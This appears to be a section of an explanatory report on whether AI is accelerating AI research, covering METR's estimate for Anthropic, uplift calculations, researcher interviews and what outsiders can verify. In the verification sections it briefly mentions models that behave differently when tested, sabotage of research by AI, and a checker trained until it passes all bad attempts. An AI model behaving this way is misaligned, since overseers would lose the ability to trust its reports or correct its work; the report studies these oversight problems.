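The best evidence about partial automation comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI use, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

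*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access to information from Anthropic as unprecedented. The information included measurements from several stages of training, scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own forecasts and analyses of how much AI speeds the company up. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

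The published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024, a longer baseline than the twelve months in Cotra's summary.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
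| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress.

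METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response to the report, gives the same figure.

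Most of the support for that 80% is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and its redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together, so even the unredacted report might not settle the matter.

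METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but the supporting analysis is redacted. That analysis bears directly on how well labour can replace experiment compute. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

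Outsiders have proposed other explanations for the published scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's scores sped up only once, so Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning a year later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a rise at 1.63 times the old rate.

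Both explanations are compatible with METR's view that AI did not cause all of the early acceleration. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that AI is the main reason the pace has lasted, and the redacted evidence matters most for that claim. More time would help to tell them apart. A single change in training methods should raise the pace once, and that rise may last or may fade as the method yields smaller gains, whereas feedback that grows stronger should make the pace keep rising.

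If METR is broadly right, progress sped up a lot before AI could do all the work itself. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw early signs that it soon might. This would be evidence that progress can speed up substantially while humans still do some of the work, but it would not rule out a further jump once AI can do every step.

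### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers' work, and Cotra estimated how much more. Researchers speed up only the algorithmic part of effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth:

required speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ algorithms' share of normal growth

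Doubling overall progress therefore takes a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress if algorithms normally supply half of the growth, as in Anthropic's example, and a 2.5-fold one if they supply two-thirds. For AI's estimated contribution of 1.7, the same formula gives a speed-up of between 2 and 2.4. Cotra allows for this uncertainty with a range of two to three. Under her square-root rule, labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up, so between fourfold and ninefold.

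This is the uplift needed at the beginning, and it has to keep growing because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency each grew about threefold a year, so tripling efficiency took a tripling of research effort. At the low end, where algorithmic progress runs at twice its old pace, efficiency grows ninefold a year, so research effort must too. Hiring and new chips still supply a threefold increase. AI has to supply the remaining factor of three, and under the square-root rule this requires labour uplift to rise ninefold every year. An uplift that started at four would need to reach ten after five months and 36 after a year. If it stayed at four, progress would gradually fall back to its old pace.

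Cotra estimates that today's uplift is about tenfold, though this estimate is very uncertain. She compares this to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. That is better than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up through hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

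Staff report an uplift of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's estimate, but people have overestimated AI's help before. Kwa estimated the gain from coding agents at about 2.5-fold in the second quarter of 2026, so either the uplift grew roughly fourfold in five or six months, AI was already helping substantially with other work, or one of the two figures is wrong. Cotra's figure is especially sensitive to the weight given to labour. If labour had two-thirds of the weight instead of half, the initial uplift needed for a threefold speed-up would be 5.2 (3^1.5) instead of nine.

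Few forecasters expected such large numbers. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to match the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone during 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. Two of their methods give dates for this without requiring a sudden jump. The simplest extends the current trend in research taste without any further acceleration and gives July or September 2027. The other extrapolates staff's self-reported uplift and gives mid-2028.

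Anthropic told investors before going public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

### Rerunning the calibration

A doubled pace is not necessarily self-sustaining. In the original calibration, each extra ECI point had to raise research effort by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself, but the observed figure was about 9%. The update that follows puts the newer figures into the same formula, and neither METR nor Cunningham and colleagues published it.

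On METR's chart, AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. The AECI and ECI scales seem comparable, because at the ECI formula's 6.5 points per e-fold increase in effective compute, the old AECI pace of about 15 points a year implies roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. That is close to the ninefold growth in Anthropic's own example of a normal year. If labour uplift rose from none to tenfold over those 29 points, the gain per point is ln 10 ÷ 29 = 0.079, or about 8%. Multiplying the three factors gives 1 × 0.079 × 6.5 = 0.52, well below the threshold of one.

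| Rise in labour uplift | Points | Gain per point | Product if labour is all of research effort | Product if labour is half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: none to fourfold | 16 | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| None to tenfold, October 2025 to October 2026 | 29 | 7.9% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| None to twelvefold, same period | 29 | 8.6% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 2.5-fold to tenfold, mid-May to late October 2026 | 13 | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.34 |

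The much larger uplift hardly changes the result, because Anthropic's models also gained many more points. The last row, which starts from Kwa's figure, suggests that the effect per point may be rising, but it combines two estimates made by different methods. The second and third rows slightly overstate the effect, because staff already reported a 50% productivity gain in 2025.

The return to research matters more than any of these differences. The table assumes a return of one, based on years when growth was steadier. If labour made up all of research effort, the product in the second row would exceed one at any return above 1.9, which is within the range of earlier estimates. If labour made up half, the return would have to exceed 3.9. Anthropic's estimates of recent algorithmic progress would help determine the return, but they are among the redacted evidence.

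The update therefore cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. It isn't independent evidence for a tenfold uplift either, because Cotra derived that number from METR's estimate of the pace. The update also averages over months when the numbers of staff and chips were growing. And if nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, much of the rise in AECI is weak evidence of how AI affects research.

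### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes on the rest of AI research. A scientist at a frontier company thought a model that excels at coding "is almost already very good" at machine-learning research.

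Most of the others expected coding to be the easier part. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already generate plenty of both. A PhD student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but models tend to learn what is typical. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the exceptions.

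The scientist who rated coding so highly also gave the clearest account of a single threshold. In this scientist's view, a model reaches a "bootstrapping level" when it can evaluate and rank its own answers, and human time then stops limiting progress. But removing that limit produces a jump only if another limit doesn't soon take its place. Of the 25 interviewees, 11 raised compute as a possible constraint and five raised data.

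Another frontier-company scientist expected self-improvement to be "much more gradual", rather than absent today and suddenly working one day. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews, but only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether. Twenty people named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

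These numbers come from a small, non-random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited some participants because they had written about the subject. Interviewees also received a definition of an intelligence explosion that combined two ideas, a process that is self-sustaining and one that no longer needs human intervention. Someone who expected people to stay involved while progress kept accelerating would have had trouble answering.

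The interviews took place before the acceleration at Anthropic. One nonprofit researcher suggested watching for AI that gives researchers a tenfold uplift, and others pointed to agents that can complete tasks of 40 hours or more. If Cotra's inference and the trend in time horizons are right, AI had roughly reached both milestones by October 2026, while people were still doing the most important parts of model training.

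## What outsiders can verify

Cotra inferred the tenfold uplift from figures that Anthropic let METR publish. Outsiders depend on what companies let them see to check that estimate, or to find out whether AI has reached one of the five candidate thresholds or feedback strength has exceeded 1.

### Three levels of access

Anyone can pay to use a released model and test it without the company's cooperation. Other people can repeat the tests, but the results apply only to models on sale. A company's published figures can cover its internal work, but the company decides what to count and when to publish. Assessors working inside a company can examine its records and question its staff, but the public has to trust their summary.

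The terms of inside access vary a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of Anthropic's safety case for METR. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR had much wider access for its November assessment. Anthropic could still redact the results, but METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

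The main weakness of public testing is that it misses unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then Anthropic's top model. Testing every model Anthropic sold could have revealed nothing about Model 2. Public tests can therefore show that a company has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment is the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

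### Evidence for each threshold

The table covers the five candidate thresholds and, in its last row, feedback strength. The delay starts when a company first reaches each threshold.

| Threshold | Evidence that AI has reached it | Who could get the evidence | Delay | What could imitate or hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coding | Maintainers prefer its work to that of the best engineers, and it is faster and cheaper | Anyone, once the model is on sale | Weeks after release | Leaked test problems; a stronger unreleased model |
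| Autonomous experimentation | Independent reruns confirm its results on new questions | Evaluators with chips, for small models; the company, for large ones | Weeks to months after release | Lucky runs and easy problems; poor test software |
| Research taste | Its choices yield more progress per unit of experiment compute than people's choices | Assessors with internal records | Months, until the experiments finish | Unreported failures; extra compute |
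| Reliability over weeks | It completes most month-long projects without help | The company, or assessors with its logs | Months | Unrecorded human help; too few long tests |
| Self-verification | Its verdicts match later results, even after it has trained on them | Assessors with training records | Months | Errors that the model and its checker share |
| Feedback strength above one | Growth in algorithmic efficiency keeps speeding up after correcting for staff and chips | Assessors with several years of data | A year or more | Hiring, new chips or a one-off change in method |

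Coding is the easiest ability to test because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. An evaluator could give the same unfinished tasks to a model and to excellent engineers, record the time and cost, and ask maintainers to judge the results without knowing who did which. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that test problems taken from public sites can leak into training data and inflate scores. New or private tasks avoid this. But companies keep the software behind their largest training runs private, and a model that beats the best engineers on public projects could still make costly mistakes there.

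An evaluator can test autonomous experimentation by giving the agent a question whose answer is already known, planting a silent bug, and checking whether the agent finds it. Rerunning the agent's experiments would expose results that were due to luck. Outsiders can afford this for small models, but only the company can find out whether a result holds at full scale. A low score is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues note that results depend on the software around the model, and a company may have better software than the evaluator.

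Assessors need a company's internal records to judge its research taste, because outsiders see the ideas that worked but not the ones that failed. A company that announces six improvements might have run 100 experiments or 300. Running 300 would mean a success rate of 2% instead of 6%, which implies much worse taste, and would take three times the compute. The records would need to show which ideas the company considered, who or what chose among them, and how much compute each one used. They still would not show whether the rejected ideas were bad unless the company had tested a random sample of them.

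Reliability over weeks is hard to measure because long tests are scarce. When METR tested Mythos, only five of its 228 tasks were rated at 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported. Building more long tests would help, but a small number of them would still give an imprecise estimate. An agent that completed 16 of 20 month-long projects, for example, would have an 80% success rate with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. A company could get a better estimate from its own logs because its agents attempt far more projects than that. The logs would have to record every time a person stepped in, because even one unrecorded hint could make an agent look more reliable than it is.

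An outsider can test how well a released model checks work by asking it to grade work of known quality. This test doesn't show what happens when the company trains on the model's grades. In the earlier example, one round of training took a checker from passing a tenth of bad attempts to passing all of them. Assessors would therefore have to repeat the test after each round, using results the model had no part in grading. Chan and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a model might check its work more honestly in a test than in use.

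Feedback strength depends on how the pace of discovery changes from one generation to the next, so no test of a single model can measure it. METR used a year of data from Anthropic to estimate one increase in pace, and got a range of 1.5 to 2.8. To show that the pace was still rising, METR would need a second comparison at least as precise. It would also have to separate AI's effect from other changes, such as hiring, which one Anthropic researcher told METR was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. If feedback strength were only slightly above one, its effect could stay hidden for years, as it does in Burtsev's model.

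### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing and how well people oversee the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the data needed to estimate each of the three factors in the feedback condition. The table matches the measures to the data.

| Part of the feedback condition | Measures from Chan and colleagues | Data that Cunningham and colleagues ask for |
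|---|---|---|
| Return to research: growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Return to research: growth in research effort | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; division of compute between activities; compute's share of research spending | Staff by role and seniority; spending on experiments and on running AI; total research spending, adjusted for prices |
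| Response of research effort to capability | Scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; staff surveys; researchers' use of time; AI's part in major decisions | Share of research spending that goes on running AI; randomised trials of better models; agents' results on real training problems |
| Response of capability to efficiency | None directly | Efficiency gains at several sizes of model |
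| None, because they concern oversight | Tests of whether reviewers catch sabotage; tests for misbehaviour; defects found in AI's work; real attempts to subvert research; lists of what AI may do without approval | None |

One number in the table would be especially informative. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI, as opposed to experiments and salaries. If a company divides its budget as efficiently as it can, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which a 1% increase in that input raises research effort. The second factor is then

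response of effort to capability = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI

where γ is how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Older estimates put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, which means that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers.

The earlier calibration required this factor to exceed about 0.15. With γ at 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running AI to reach that level. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. If the return to research is 2.1 instead of one, the required share falls to between 24% and 49%. If a company published its share, outsiders could check the condition without relying on staff's estimates of their own productivity. The answer would still be rough, because the estimates of γ combine two studies that used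 different tasks and generations of models.

The growth of algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure. Chan and colleagues note that a fall in the compute needed for a fixed score can come from better data or larger training runs as well as better algorithms. The gain may also depend on the model's size. In a comparison they cite, transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one amount of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that amount. A company could make its researchers look much more productive by reporting only the second figure, so Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates at several sizes.

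They also want to know how well labour can replace experiment compute. Giving teams random amounts of each would be expensive, but a company could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If a manager expected little from doubling either alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest the two are poor substitutes. Such answers are only opinions, though managers already make similar judgements when they set budgets.

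Staff numbers, one proposed measure of automation, are easy to misread. They could fall as AI takes over research, but Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable while people still do the steps AI can't, so staff numbers may instead rise until shortly before full automation. How researchers spend their time would be more informative. If software recorded this automatically, a shift from writing code to reviewing AI's code would show up within weeks, although many employees would dislike the monitoring.

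Companies have reasons to keep the most useful figures private. Reporting AI's part in major decisions would reveal a company's strategy, and a list of attempted sabotage by its own models would worry its customers. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report these figures to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect individual companies but could hide one that was accelerating much faster than the rest.

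Someone also has to decide how to act on these measurements. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that the proposals don't establish what value of each measure would indicate too much risk, and that defect counts arrive late. Anthropic has reported figures on productivity, AI's role in development and the company's ability to oversee its agents, but has not proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits.

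### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

METR's reviews of two Anthropic risk reports show how much outside reviewers depend on inside access. In the first report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It criticised the size and wording of a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It based its agreement on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR asked Anthropic for better surveys and for indicators that would give earlier warning.

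Outside evidence was enough in February because Opus 4.6 was on sale and seemed well short of automating research. By summer the answer was less clear. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in its August report, which covered models up to 15 July. But it was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity.

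Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in the public version. Brinsa describes a private version that was less confident. Anthropic's best guess there was slightly under two, which it suspected was too high, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as about two than as less than two.

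The wording matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. If the best estimate is 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic had reasons to think its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but readers could not tell from the public statement how close the estimate was to two.

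METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then, 16 weeks had passed since the report's cut-off date, and at the recent pace of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the ECI, its best models would have gained another nine points. The review might have come sooner if someone had commissioned it earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

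In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra cites the statement from the company's S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. The statement is more candid than the August wording, though three and a half months of further progress could explain some of the change. Companies can be sued for misleading statements in an S-1, which encourages them to disclose risks, but claims of rapid progress may also attract buyers. The filing is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to tell investors than of how fast its research was going.

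Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them. Openness does carry a risk, since publishing the evidence of an acceleration could help competitors achieve one too. Confidential reporting would avoid that risk, but the public would still be relying on someone else's judgement.
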